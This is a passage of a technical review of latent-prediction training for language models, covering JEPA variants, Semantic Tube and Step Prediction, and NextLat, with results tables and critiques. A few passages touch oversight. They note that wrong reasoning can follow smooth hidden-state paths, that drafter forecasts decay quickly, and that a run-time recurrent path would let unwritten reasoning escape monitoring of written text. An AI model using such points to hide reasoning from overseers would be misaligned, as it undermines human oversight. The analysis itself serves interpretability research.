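ER-JEPA adds replay to LLM-JEPA. It stores earlier training pairs and, at each step, applies both losses to some of them again. The finished model does not include the stored pairs. At the same compute budget, accuracy on regular expressions rose to 83.7%. But a control that applied the additional loss to the current batch, with no stored examples, reached 81.2%, so most of the improvement over LLM-JEPA did not depend on replay.

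In the replay experiment, LLM-JEPA still made errors when the cosine similarity between a description's vector and its expression's vector was close to 1. The model with replay answered more questions correctly even though its similarities were slightly lower. Beyond some point, then, bringing the two vectors closer did not make the written answer more reliable.

### How the hidden states changed

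Huang and colleagues subtracted each expression's vector from its description's vector and stacked the differences into a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the differences extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If every expression had the same offset from its description, all the rows would be equal and only one singular value would be nonzero. They also found the matrix $X$ that best maps description vectors to expression vectors, and recorded the remaining error.

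| Llama-3.2-1B | Average of the top 100 singular values | Error of the best linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 310.7 | 3,953 |
| Token loss only | 341.8 | 3,035 |
| LLM-JEPA, $k = 1$ | 94.8 | 4.5 |
| LLM-JEPA, $k = 0$ | 16.8 | 4.0 |

LLM-JEPA training changes the model's representations greatly. Afterwards, a linear map takes the vectors for descriptions almost exactly to those for expressions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this simple relation may underlie the better accuracy. They also show t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a page so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The plots have a clear structure after LLM-JEPA training, while ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the original model's structure.

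The accuracy figures only weakly support the suggested link. Going from $k = 1$ to $k = 0$ cuts the average singular value by a factor of more than five, but both settings score between 70% and 72%, so a tidier relation between the two texts doesn't reliably produce better expressions.

Both measures would also improve under partial collapse. If the vectors for all descriptions moved close to one point and those for all expressions close to another, the differences between them would be nearly constant and a linear map would fit well, but the vectors would no longer distinguish one expression from another. The model could still write correct expressions because it can attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens. The t-SNE plots are some evidence against collapse, but they don't reliably show absolute distances. Measuring the spread of the descriptions and of the expressions separately would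 test for collapse directly, but neither number in the table does this.

### Straightening the path of a single text

Most text does not come in pairs. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, take both views from a single text instead. They pick three random positions $s < r < t$ and compare the change in the hidden state from $s$ to $r$ with the change from $r$ to $t$:

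$$L_{\text{STP}} = 1 - \cos(h_r - h_s,\ h_t - h_r)$$

Each difference represents what a stretch of text added, given everything before it. For example, after "The capital of", the word "France" should move the state toward "Paris", and after "The language of", it should move the state toward "French". The loss is zero if the second stretch moves the state in the same direction as the first. The loss requires no predictor, and the normal forward pass already computes all three vectors, so it adds negligible computation.

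Suppose the hidden states had only two components, with $h_s = (0, 0)$ and $h_r = (2, 0)$, so the first change points to the right. If $h_t = (5, 0)$, the second change is $(3, 0)$, the cosine is 1 and the loss is 0. If $h_t = (3, 1)$, the second change is $(1, 1)$, the cosine is 0.71 and the loss is 0.29. A right-angled turn to $(2, 3)$ gives a loss of 1, and going back to $(1, 0)$ gives a loss of 2. The loss does not depend on the length of the second change, so a tiny step to $(2.1, 0)$ also gives a loss of 0.

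Huang and colleagues justify this loss with their geodesic hypothesis. A geodesic is the straightest possible path on a curved surface, such as a great circle on a globe, and any short stretch of it looks like a straight line. According to the hypothesis, the hidden states of an error-free text follow a geodesic, so movement along the path is signal and movement at right angles to it is noise. They argue that token training can't remove all the noise, because the output head gives the right token its highest score across a whole region of hidden states. The latent loss is supposed to confine the states to a narrow tube around the path.

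Huang and colleagues borrow the idea of a straightest path from the principle of least action in physics. Transformer training does not guarantee that this principle applies, so the case for it rests on the experiments. The measured losses do not fit a noisy straight line well. In ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B on regular expressions, $L_{\text{STP}}$ was about 1.4, which they liken to erratic Brownian motion. A random walk in many dimensions would score about 1, because its successive steps are unrelated and therefore nearly perpendicular. Three hidden states drawn independently from the same distribution would score about 1.5, because $h_r$ appears in the two differences with opposite signs, which pushes their cosine toward $-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

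On this measure, the ordinary final-layer states are more like a series of almost unrelated points than a path. That makes sense because these vectors are used to predict the next token, which can change completely from one position to the next. The loss produced most of the straightness seen after training, whether or not it was already present beneath the noise.

The resulting tube is also wide. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the loss fell to 0.6, which corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees. Huang and colleagues prove that if the loss is at most $\epsilon$ and the two endpoints are correct, the sideways part of $h_r - h_s$ is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times the length of the whole vector. This limit is 14% of the length when $\epsilon = 0.01$ but 110% when $\epsilon = 0.6$, which rules out nothing because the sideways part can't be longer than the vector itself. The proof also relies on a small-angle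 approximation.

Increasing the latent loss's weight $\lambda$ to push the states closer to a straight line helped only up to a point. Accuracy on regular expressions peaked at $\lambda = 0.02$ and was slightly lower at 0.08, and for most models and datasets the best value lay between 0.01 and 0.08. Above the best value, accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the natural curvature of geodesics, but a latent loss that interfered with token prediction would have the same effect.

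### The sixteen-fold saving and its conditions

Huang and colleagues report that Semantic Tube Prediction was more accurate than both ordinary fine-tuning and LLM-JEPA on six datasets. Their most striking result is that it needed much less training data. They fine-tuned Llama models on random subsets of NL-RX-SYNTH, ranging from one half to one thirty-second of the training set. Halving the data barely changed the 1B model's accuracy with the latent loss, but lowered it with ordinary fine-tuning. With the latent loss, one sixteenth of the data was enough to match ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The 3B and 8B models showed a similar trend.

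Huang and colleagues reduced the number of training examples but not the computation. With one sixteenth of the data, they trained for sixteen times as many epochs, so the model processed about as much text as before. The reduction is also specific to a small, synthetic dataset. NL-RX-SYNTH has only 10,000 pairs, and a model trained on a few hundred may already have seen most of the patterns in the rest. The full-data baseline was also rather weak, since OLMo-2-1B reaches 87% on the same task with ordinary fine-tuning.

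These conditions make it hard to accept Huang and colleagues' largest claim, that the result violates the data term of Chinchilla-style scaling laws. The Chinchilla law describes how token loss falls as developers pretrain models on more text, whereas this result concerns exact-match accuracy after fine-tuning a pretrained model on regular expressions. To challenge the law, they would have to show a similar data saving in pretraining, and they have not reported one.

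The explanation for the saving also rests on indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues say that measuring the signal-to-noise ratio in hidden states is intractable, so they infer a better ratio from better accuracy. But their formula gives only the lowest error rate possible at a given ratio. A model can do worse than that minimum, so the ordinary model might have an equally good ratio and be less accurate for another reason, such as overfitting.

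The tube loss seems less restrictive than LLM-JEPA in one respect. NL-RX-SYNTH contains expressions that end in `.*` and, 35 times less often, expressions that end in `.*.*`. LLM-JEPA got 68.9% of the first group right but only 32.0% of the second, which suggests that it mostly learned the common ending. Fine-tuning with the tube loss got 88.5% and 68.0% right. With the tube loss, the differences between description and expression vectors have singular values like those from LLM-JEPA when scaled to length one, but like those from ordinary fine-tuning at their original lengths, so the loss organises the directions of these differences and leaves their lengths free to vary.

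### From random tokens to reasoning steps

Random positions usually fall in the middle of a thought. Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, a single-author course project, applied the same loss only at the boundaries between the steps of a written solution. Yuan put a marker token after every paragraph of 6,132 solutions to competition mathematics problems, took the hidden states $z_0, z_1, z_2, \ldots$ at the markers, and trained three small models to make consecutive changes parallel. The test was whether a straight line through two steps predicts the next:

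$$\hat{z}_{k+1} = z_k + (z_k - z_{k-1})$$

Yuan divides the squared error by the squared length of the true vector, so a value of 1 means the error is as long as the vector itself. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 3,400 worked solutions, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Error one step ahead | GSM8K accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.955 | 68.8 |
| Token loss only | 0.600 | 73.0 |
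| Token loss and random-token tube loss | 0.226 | 66.9 |
| Token loss and step loss | 0.006 | 73.0 |
| Step loss only | 0.006 | 69.3 |

The step loss made the next state 168 times more predictable than in the original model, compared with 4 times for the random-token version. This comparison favours the step loss because Yuan measures predictability at the same positions where that loss trains the model. Still, the predictions carry usable information. When Yuan passed the predicted state through the output head, the top token matched that of the true state 93.4% of the time, up from 19.1% without fine-tuning. The match rate fell to 71.1% two steps ahead and 34.1% three steps ahead.

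Neither loss improved accuracy on GSM8K. The models trained with and without the step loss each solved 963 of the 1,319 problems. The model trained with the random-token loss did worse than the model with no fine-tuning, in contrast to Huang and colleagues' results. The random-token loss may have been weighted too heavily. Yuan gave the step loss a weight of 1, and if the random-token loss had the same weight, it was 200 times the value that Huang and colleagues found best for GSM8K with Llama.

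The paths were also smooth curves rather than straight lines. A small neural network trained to correct the straight-line forecast cut the remaining error by a factor of about 3.5 one step ahead and 12 three steps ahead. This fits the weaker part of the geodesic hypothesis, that paths are straight over short distances, at least once training has imposed that shape.

Yuan then tested whether smoothness could be used to detect mistakes. At separating correct from incorrect solutions, it had an AUC of 0.509 before training with the step loss and 0.564 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was worse than guessing at locating the faulty step. A wrong solution can evidently follow as smooth a path as a right one, which matters for anyone who hopes to monitor reasoning by the shape of its path.

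Yuan instead wanted predictable states because they could help future models reason in hidden states and skip some of the written steps. A loss that leaves no extra components in the model after training could therefore make it easier to add a run-time latent path later, although Yuan did not build one.

### Larger drift without more forgetting

Nam's DLLM-JEPA applies the latent loss to masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a row of masked positions over many rounds. These models already train on partly masked text, so two different maskings of one text can serve as the two views. The main model receives a version with 20% of the tokens masked and predicts the missing ones. A small predictor uses the average of the main model's hidden states to predict the corresponding average for a version with 70% masked, which a moving-average copy of the model encodes without gradients.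 The predictor's input therefore usually reflects more of the text than the 70%-masked encoding it predicts, which should reduce the ambiguity that Dinh and Vo describe. A training step takes four units of compute, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and six for LLM-JEPA.

Nam fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on four tasks. In his main comparison, each prompt included four worked examples. The largest gain there, 18.7 points for LLaDA on GSM8K, comes from one seed on which the ordinary model did unusually badly. Over three seeds, the average rose from 55.1% to 58.1%, with standard deviations of 8.9 and 3.9 points. With a lower learning rate and different masking rates, it rose from 65.2% to 67.1%, and the results varied much less.

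These gentler settings raised scores more than the latent loss did. When the models answered without worked examples in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning scored 40.2% with the original settings and 65.2% with the gentler ones. The best latent-loss configuration with the original settings scored 48.8%.

Nam also measured how much fine-tuning changed the models, in two ways. Geometric drift is one minus the cosine between the original and fine-tuned models' average hidden states in a given layer, measured on 100 Wikipedia passages. Functional forgetting is the increase in the model's loss when it fills in masked words in Wikipedia text. A model with more geometric drift might be expected to lose more of its old behaviour.

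On GSM8K, the latent loss multiplied LLaDA's drift by 1.36 with the original settings and by 3.60 with the gentler ones, and Dream's by 1.28. But forgetting fell by 43 to 58% on the three tasks where Nam measured it. He interprets this to mean that the loss redirects the changes toward ones that help with the task and leave the old behaviour mostly intact. In the abstract of *DLLM-JEPA* on the ICML conference site, he claims only "comparable or lower functional forgetting", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

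The extra drift did not appear on every task. For regular expressions and Python the ratios were 0.94 and 0.99, so the hidden states moved about as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The factor of 3.60 comes from a single seed, and with those settings neither model forgot anything measurable. The Wikipedia loss changed by $-0.0004$ with ordinary fine-tuning and by $-0.0017$ with the latent loss. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two models scored within half a point of each other. Across runs, drift and forgetting correlated at 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with the latent loss. With ten runs of each kind, this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$).

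Nam checked for collapse and found none. On 100 Wikipedia passages, the effective rank of the averaged vectors was 42 to 44 both before and after training, and their variance hardly changed. The larger drift therefore rearranged the vectors without reducing their variety. On GSM8K, the drift was greatest in the middle layers, where people usually apply steering. A probe or steering direction fitted to the original model may therefore need refitting, even when the model's output on ordinary text looks the same.

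## NextLat: predicting the model's own next hidden state

Most of the designs so far adjust an already trained model, and several need paired texts. Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat, works from the start of training and on any text. Teoh and colleagues at Microsoft Research published it in November 2025 and have since revised it. They train a small network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token.

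NextLat is motivated by a difference between transformers and recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, so it has to compress the past. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token and can look any of them up, so it doesn't have to compress them. Teoh and colleagues argue that transformers therefore often learn shortcuts that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. NextLat is meant to restore the pressure to compress without changing the transformer itself.

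### The small network and its losses

The small network receives the next token as an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The network has three layers, and its output is a correction to the current state:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

The network gets no earlier tokens and no earlier hidden states. In "Thanks for all the fish", if "Thanks for all" affects the hidden state at "fish", the state at "the" must already contain the information needed to predict that effect, or the prediction will be wrong.

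The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_h L_h + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{token}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. $L_h$ compares the predicted hidden state with the true one using the Smooth L1 loss. In its usual form, an error of $e$ in one component adds $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ to the loss if $|e| < 1$ and $|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}$ otherwise, so a few large errors don't dominate.

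$L_{\text{KL}}$ passes both states through the output head and compares the resulting token distributions:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\bigr)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the true state gives "and" and a full stop a probability of 0.5 each, while the predicted state gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. This term penalizes errors in $\hat h_{t+1}$ that would change the predicted words, even when the predicted state is close to the true one in distance.

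A stop-gradient holds the target $h_{t+1}$ fixed, so the latent loss's gradient reaches the transformer only through the small network and $h_t$. Teoh and colleagues also freeze the output head in $L_{\text{KL}}$, because the head could otherwise reduce the mismatch by becoming less sensitive to the hidden state. In a test on short stories, removing the stop-gradient from the target lowered both latent losses by about 0.02, but the hidden states were most informative about later tokens when both the stop-gradient and the frozen head were used.

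The horizon, $d$, sets how many states ahead the network predicts. At $d = 1$, it predicts only the next state. At $d = 8$, it feeds each prediction back in with the next true token until it has predicted eight states, and the loss averages the errors. Longer horizons slow training because the predictions run one after another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained at 3.09 steps per second with $d = 1$, the same speed as ordinary training, and at 1.73 with $d = 8$.

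$L_{\text{KL}}$ also takes a lot of memory. With 33,000 tokens in a batch and a vocabulary of 50,257, one matrix of token scores has 1.7 billion entries, or 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The direct calculation needs such a matrix for the true states and another for the predicted ones. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, shows how to avoid storing them. If $W$ is the output head's matrix, $p$ and $\hat p$ are the true and predicted states' distributions, and $x$ is the actual token written as a vector with a single 1, the gradient with respect to the predicted state is

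$$W^\top(\hat p - p) = W^\top(\hat p - x) - W^\top(p - x)$$

Both terms on the right are gradients of ordinary cross-entropy losses, and existing software computes those without keeping the full matrices.

### The belief-state theorem

A belief state is a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting the future. If $b_t$ is the summary after $t$ tokens of a text with $T$ tokens, then

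$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t})$$

In chess, the board position, plus whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, is nearly a belief state for the rest of the game. The order of the earlier moves adds little information about which moves are legal.

Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state if the output head gives the true distribution of the next token from $h_t$, and the small network exactly predicts the transformer's next hidden state from $h_t$ and the next token.

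To see why, suppose you have only $h_t$, without the text. The output head gives you the correct distribution for the next token, and you draw "fish" from it. You give $h_t$ and "fish" to the small network, which returns the exact hidden state the transformer would have computed from the full text. The output head then gives you the correct distribution for the token after that, and you repeat these steps to the end. This generates a continuation with the right probabilities, using nothing about the past except $h_t$, so $h_t$ must contain everything about the past that affects those probabilities.

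The formal proof runs backward from the end of the text. The last hidden state has only one token left to predict, so the condition on the output head is enough. Now suppose $h_{k+1}$ is a belief state. The head gives the distribution of $x_{k+1}$ from $h_k$, and $h_k$ and $x_{k+1}$ together determine $h_{k+1}$, so

$$P(x_{k+1:T} \mid h_k) = P(x_{k+1} \mid h_k)\,P(x_{k+2:T} \mid h_{k+1})$$

Both factors equal the probabilities given the full text, so $h_k$ is a belief state too. The argument uses only one-step predictions, so it already holds at $d = 1$.

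Even perfect next-token training satisfies only the condition on the output head. For example, a story might begin "Mia hid the key in the piano" and return to the key 200 words later. At most positions in between, the piano doesn't affect the next token, so the hidden state can leave it out. When the story reaches "She took the key out of the", the model can use attention to retrieve the piano from the early sentence. NextLat's small network can't look back at that sentence. If one hidden state includes the piano but the previous one doesn't, the network mispredicts, and the gradient favours adding the piano to the earlier state. That earlier state is also the target for the position before it, so the gradient favours adding the piano there too, and so on back through the story.

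The Belief State Transformer, which Langford (2025) presented in a talk at Microsoft Research Forum, was an earlier attempt to get belief states from a transformer. It adds a second encoder that reads the text backward. It has a guarantee similar to NextLat's but takes a lot of time and memory to train. Teoh and colleagues measured 0.89 training steps per second for it, less than a third of NextLat's speed at $d = 1$, even after cutting its training signal to a tenth to save memory.

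The theorem assumes that both conditions hold exactly, which no trained model achieves. It doesn't limit how much $h_t$ can leave out when the losses are merely small, and Hong treats separately the question of when a small latent loss fails to control the model's predictions. The published claim has become more careful. In an earlier abstract, for NeurIPS's *Keynote #7 Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, the latents "provably converge to belief states", while in the current one they converge "towards" belief states.

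The theorem also doesn't show that the summary is compact, despite the paper's title. A vector that recorded every past token would satisfy the definition of a belief state. Any compression has to come from the vector's limited size or from what is easy to learn, so researchers have to measure it.

In a standard transformer, later positions attend to vectors below the top layer and never read the final-layer state $h_t$, so NextLat doesn't make $h_t$ the model's memory either. A perfect NextLat model would have a complete summary in $h_t$, but erasing the piano from it would change only the prediction of the next token. The model could still retrieve the piano from its lower layers afterwards.

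### Street maps and number puzzles

Teoh and colleagues tested compression on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true map is known. They trained 48-layer models with 88 million parameters on 91 million random routes, written as sequences of turns. They then had the models write routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data. In a harder version of this test, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time and checked whether the model still reached the destination.

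Sequence compression tests whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. The model receives two different routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination, and the score is the share of such pairs that it continues identically. The table also gives the effective rank of the hidden states. It includes a model trained with multi-token prediction, which trains extra output layers to predict later tokens. That model and NextLat both used a horizon of eight.

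| Training | Valid routes, % | Valid routes with detours, % | Sequence compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0 | 85.0 | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1 | 95.0 | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| NextLat | 98.7 | 95.0 | 0.71 | 52.7 |

Every model chose legal next turns 100% of the time on ordinary routes, so next-token accuracy did not distinguish them. NextLat used less than a third as many dimensions as plain training and handled detours much better. But multi-token prediction used nearly the same number of dimensions as NextLat and scored the same on detours, so I would attribute most of both gains to training the model to predict further ahead, whether it predicts tokens or vectors.

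The clearest advantage of latent prediction here is a modest one in sequence compression. NextLat scores 0.71, which is closer to plain training's score than to the 1.00 of a perfect map. Multi-token prediction cut the rank by almost two thirds without improving sequence compression, so a low rank is not good evidence that a model has merged equivalent histories. Teoh and colleagues also reconstructed each model's implied street map. NextLat's had fewer impossible streets, and most of its errors were local.

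Countdown is a number puzzle where planning helps. Given 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is $90 \times 8 = 720$, then $50 - 20 = 30$, then $720 \div 30 = 24$. Teoh and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 500,000 puzzles, tested them on held-out targets, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Training | Horizon 1, % solved | Horizon 4, % solved | Horizon 8, % solved |
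|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| NextLat | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

The model with plain training solved 33.1%, and the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3%. NextLat's lead over multi-token prediction falls from 15.6 points at horizon 1 to 1.4 at horizon 8. Latent prediction gets most of its benefit from predicting one step ahead, while multi-token prediction needs a long horizon to come close.

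The models mostly failed in the last of the three equations, where they wrote the target as the result even though the remaining numbers could no longer make it. The mistake that ruined the solution usually came earlier, which fits the view that NextLat helps the model plan.

In an ablation at horizon 1, the model solved 50.7% of the puzzles with only the hidden-state loss $L_h$ and 38.2% with only $L_{\text{KL}}$, about the same as multi-token prediction. Matching the hidden state therefore helped far more than matching the token distribution it produces.

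In the Path-Star task, several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the end of one arm, and the model must write the path to it from the centre. Only choosing the arm requires looking ahead, because the model can then look up each next connection. During ordinary training, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can get almost every token right by lookup and never learn to choose the right arm. With five arms, it would then succeed about 20% of the time by guessing.

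NextLat solved close to 100% of the graphs in all three sizes, over five seeds. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller sizes but began to fail on the largest, which had seven arms. The Belief State Transformer's designers had reported better results, but they used fewer node labels and generated new graphs for every batch, whereas Teoh and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Teoh and colleagues also set the horizon long enough to reach the end of the arm for both NextLat and the multi-token methods, so this test doesn't show how well one-step prediction would work alone.

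### Reading up to twenty tokens ahead

The experiment most relevant to inspecting a model uses TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million simple synthetic stories. Teoh and colleagues trained 8-layer models on it with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, then froze them and fitted 20 linear probes to each model's hidden states. Each probe predicted the token at a different distance, from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. They compared each probe's cross-entropy with that of the corresponding probe on a model trained without an added loss.

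NextLat matched plain training at predicting the next token, while the Belief State Transformer and the multi-token methods did clearly worse. NextLat's hidden states also gave the best predictions of later tokens, up to 20 tokens ahead, even at $d = 1$, where no loss compared a prediction with anything beyond the next hidden state. This result fits the argument that one-step training passes information back through the text. The advantage of multi-token prediction shrank quickly for tokens further ahead.

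This is the best evidence so far that a latent loss makes a hidden state more informative to someone reading it from outside the model. The comparison controls for the information that training without the latent loss already puts there. But the probes predict how the stories in the dataset continue, and an overseer would rather know what the model itself is about to write. A probe's loss at 20 tokens ahead can also improve without the probe being able to predict the exact token. In a children's story, for example, information that the story involves a dog and a ball would improve the loss considerably.

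Teoh and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how the information is arranged. Their probes read out tokens, so the results don't show whether facts such as what a character's goal is, or that a statement is false, became easier to find.

### Small gains in a general language model

For a more realistic test, Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text from the FineWeb-Edu dataset. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average token loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

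| Training | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Perplexity, WikiText | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 17.93 | 58.82 |
| Multi-token prediction, $d = 2$ | 11.00 | 18.61 | 58.69 |
| NextLat, $d = 1$ | 10.83 | 18.39 | 58.79 |
| NextLat, $d = 2$ | 10.88 | 18.44 | 59.21 |

NextLat made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token. Perplexity rose from 10.52 to 10.88, an increase of 0.034 in the token loss. Multi-token prediction raised it more. NextLat's benchmark accuracy rose by 0.39 points at $d = 2$ and fell by 0.03 at $d = 1$. The $d = 2$ version beat plain training on five of the eight benchmarks and lost on three, including a drop of 1.3 points on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Teoh and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent. They gave every extra loss a weight of 1 because tuning at this scale was too expensive, so a better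 weight might reduce the harm to next-token prediction.

The large improvements on puzzles did not carry over to general benchmarks at this size. This is not very surprising, since Countdown and Path-Star were chosen because plain training does badly on them, and most of the multiple-choice questions don't require planning.

At this scale, the hidden-state loss also rose toward the end of training, as the learning rate fell. Changing the loss function, its weight and the stop-gradient did not fix this. The small network's predictions still became more useful over the same period, with the main model accepting more of its guesses. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the hidden states changed in scale or geometry. If so, comparing $L_h$ at two points in training does not reliably show whether the model became more predictable.

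### Drafting with the small network

In speculative decoding, the small network drafts tokens and the main model checks them. This saves time because a transformer can check eight drafted tokens in one parallel pass, but normally needs eight passes to write them.

NextLat drafts tokens with the same loop used in the proof of the theorem. The output head turns $h_t$ into a token, the small network combines the two into $\hat h_{t+1}$, the head turns $\hat h_{t+1}$ into another token, and so on. The loop can run for any number of steps, whereas the usual multi-token heads can draft only as far ahead as they were trained to predict. The main model then processes the draft and computes its own distribution at every position.

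The standard rule for checking a draft exactly preserves the main model's output distribution. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the drafter gave to token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability from the main model. The system accepts a drafted $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects $x$, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$.

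Suppose that after "Thanks for all the", the drafter gives "fish" 0.8 and "help" 0.2, while the main model gives each 0.5. The drafter proposes "fish" 80% of the time, and the system accepts it with probability $0.5/0.8$, so "fish" appears 50% of the time. The system always accepts "help", which contributes 20%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects "fish" and writes "help", the only token to which the main model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. Both words therefore appear 50% of the time, as they would if the main model wrote alone. A worse drafter would cause more rejections and slow generation, but it wouldn't change the output distribution.

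Teoh and colleagues measured generation speed on 1,024 prompts from each of four kinds of text. With $d = 2$, NextLat was 3.32 times as fast as ordinary generation on books, 3.21 times on Wikipedia, 2.87 times on mathematics and 2.38 times on code. Each of these figures is the best result over draft lengths from 2 to 10. Multi-token prediction trained at the same horizon was 1.68 to 1.75 times as fast as ordinary generation. Joint multi-token prediction, a related method, was faster than NextLat on code, at 2.61 times, when trained with $d = 4$, which requires more computation during training.

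The drafts become less accurate as they get longer, because each prediction starts from the one before. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) measured how often the small network's top token matched the main model's in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*. For NextLat on code, the agreement was 92% for the first drafted token, 42% for the third and 23% for the eighth. On web text, it fell from 64% to 25%. This decline would quickly limit an overseer who hoped to use the small network to forecast what the model will do.

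### When the path stops being training-only

If checking is exact, the path still counts as training-only even when the small network drafts tokens. The main transformer also receives only the drafted tokens, not the predicted hidden states, and each new draft starts again from a hidden state that the transformer computed from actual text. The small network therefore cannot carry unwritten reasoning from one draft to the next.

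This depends on how the developer uses the network. If the system gained more speed by accepting drafts that were merely close enough, the drafter would affect the text. Deleting the drafter would then change what the model writes, and the path would count as run-time.

A larger change would be to let the small network generate by itself. Teoh and colleagues tried this on a task that requires tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. They trained a two-layer transformer with NextLat on sequences of 12 shuffles and tested it on sequences of 36. The transformer failed on the longer sequences, as did one trained directly on 36. The small network, which took only its first hidden state from the transformer and then updated that state by itself, was over 95% accurate. It had 2.6 million parameters, while the transformer had 6.4 million.

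So the part that developers would normally throw away had learned to do something the transformer could not. That part works as a recurrent network, passing its full hidden state from one step to the next. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through written text therefore doesn't apply to it.

Kumar and Isola take up this use directly in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026). They train a transformer to compress the past into a memory vector from which a decoder can predict the future. They also train a recurrent network to predict the next memory from the current one and the next input. The loss on the recurrent network's predictions also trains the transformer to make each memory predictable from the one before. The finished model is the recurrent network, so it uses latent prediction at run time by design. Its memories drift away from the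 transformer's when it runs on its own outputs, and Kumar and Isola add a training phase to correct this.

### Tests by other researchers

Shi and colleagues report a second comparison at a similar scale, using models with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the models solved 8.77% of the problems with plain training, 9.21% with multi-token prediction and 10.58% with NextLat. HumanEval has 164 problems, so NextLat solved about three more than plain training. Several of the researchers also worked on NextLat, so this is not an independent replication.

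Shi and colleagues' own design adds a coarser prediction to reduce the drift. An attention module summarises the last few hidden states in one vector, and another small network predicts this summary several tokens ahead without being given the tokens in between. The HumanEval score rose to 11.33%, and the average number of accepted draft tokens on code rose from 3.26 to 3.41. All the added parts are removed after training.

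The independent evidence comes from much smaller models. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, from September 2026, describes three linguists' entry to the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as many words as a child might hear. The entry used one-step NextLat. Among otherwise matched models trained on 10 million words, NextLat improved the score by 0.83 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences. The NextLat models' word probabilities also fitted human reading data better.

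With 100 million words, this advantage disappeared. Plain training scored 79.81 on BLiMP and NextLat 79.75, a difference far smaller than the 1.03 points between the best and worst of three plain runs. NextLat did better on five of seven language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, but the NextLat model also had about 12.6 million more parameters in its output head. These results replicate a small benefit at one scale but don't test the belief-state claim, since the entry includes no measurements of compression or of how far ahead a probe can predict.

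In *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026), another group applies the hidden-state loss to a model that handles images and text. They use it as a regulariser, not as a way of reasoning, to make the final hidden state a better summary of the whole sequence. They cite the theorem as showing that training on this loss causes the hidden states to converge to belief states. Teoh and colleagues proved something weaker, because their theorem only covers a model that has already reached the optimum of both losses.

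For larger models, Teoh and colleagues expect that the small network will have to be about as powerful as a transformer layer. If the network could attend to the entire history, it could get the piano from there, and $h_t$ would no longer need to contain it. They therefore propose letting the network attend only to the last few hidden states. The theorem then applies to those states together, so an outsider looking for the model's summary of the past would have to read several vectors instead of one.

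## Predicting a summary of future text in place of extra tokens

Multi-token prediction was usually the closest competitor in the NextLat experiments. Its extra predictions are ordinary tokens, so anyone could read them. But each additional token needs its own prediction, so looking a hundred tokens ahead is impractical. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 instead predict a more compact target, either a list of upcoming words or a vector that summarises what comes next. All three use their latent path only during training.

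### How multi-token prediction works

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, place $n$ prediction heads on top of one shared transformer. Each head is a single transformer layer, and all of them use the same output head to produce token probabilities. Head $i$ predicts the token $i$ places ahead, and the training loss adds up their cross-entropies:

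$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t})$$

With $n = 4$, the model has to predict "for", "all", "the" and "fish" from "Thanks" alone.

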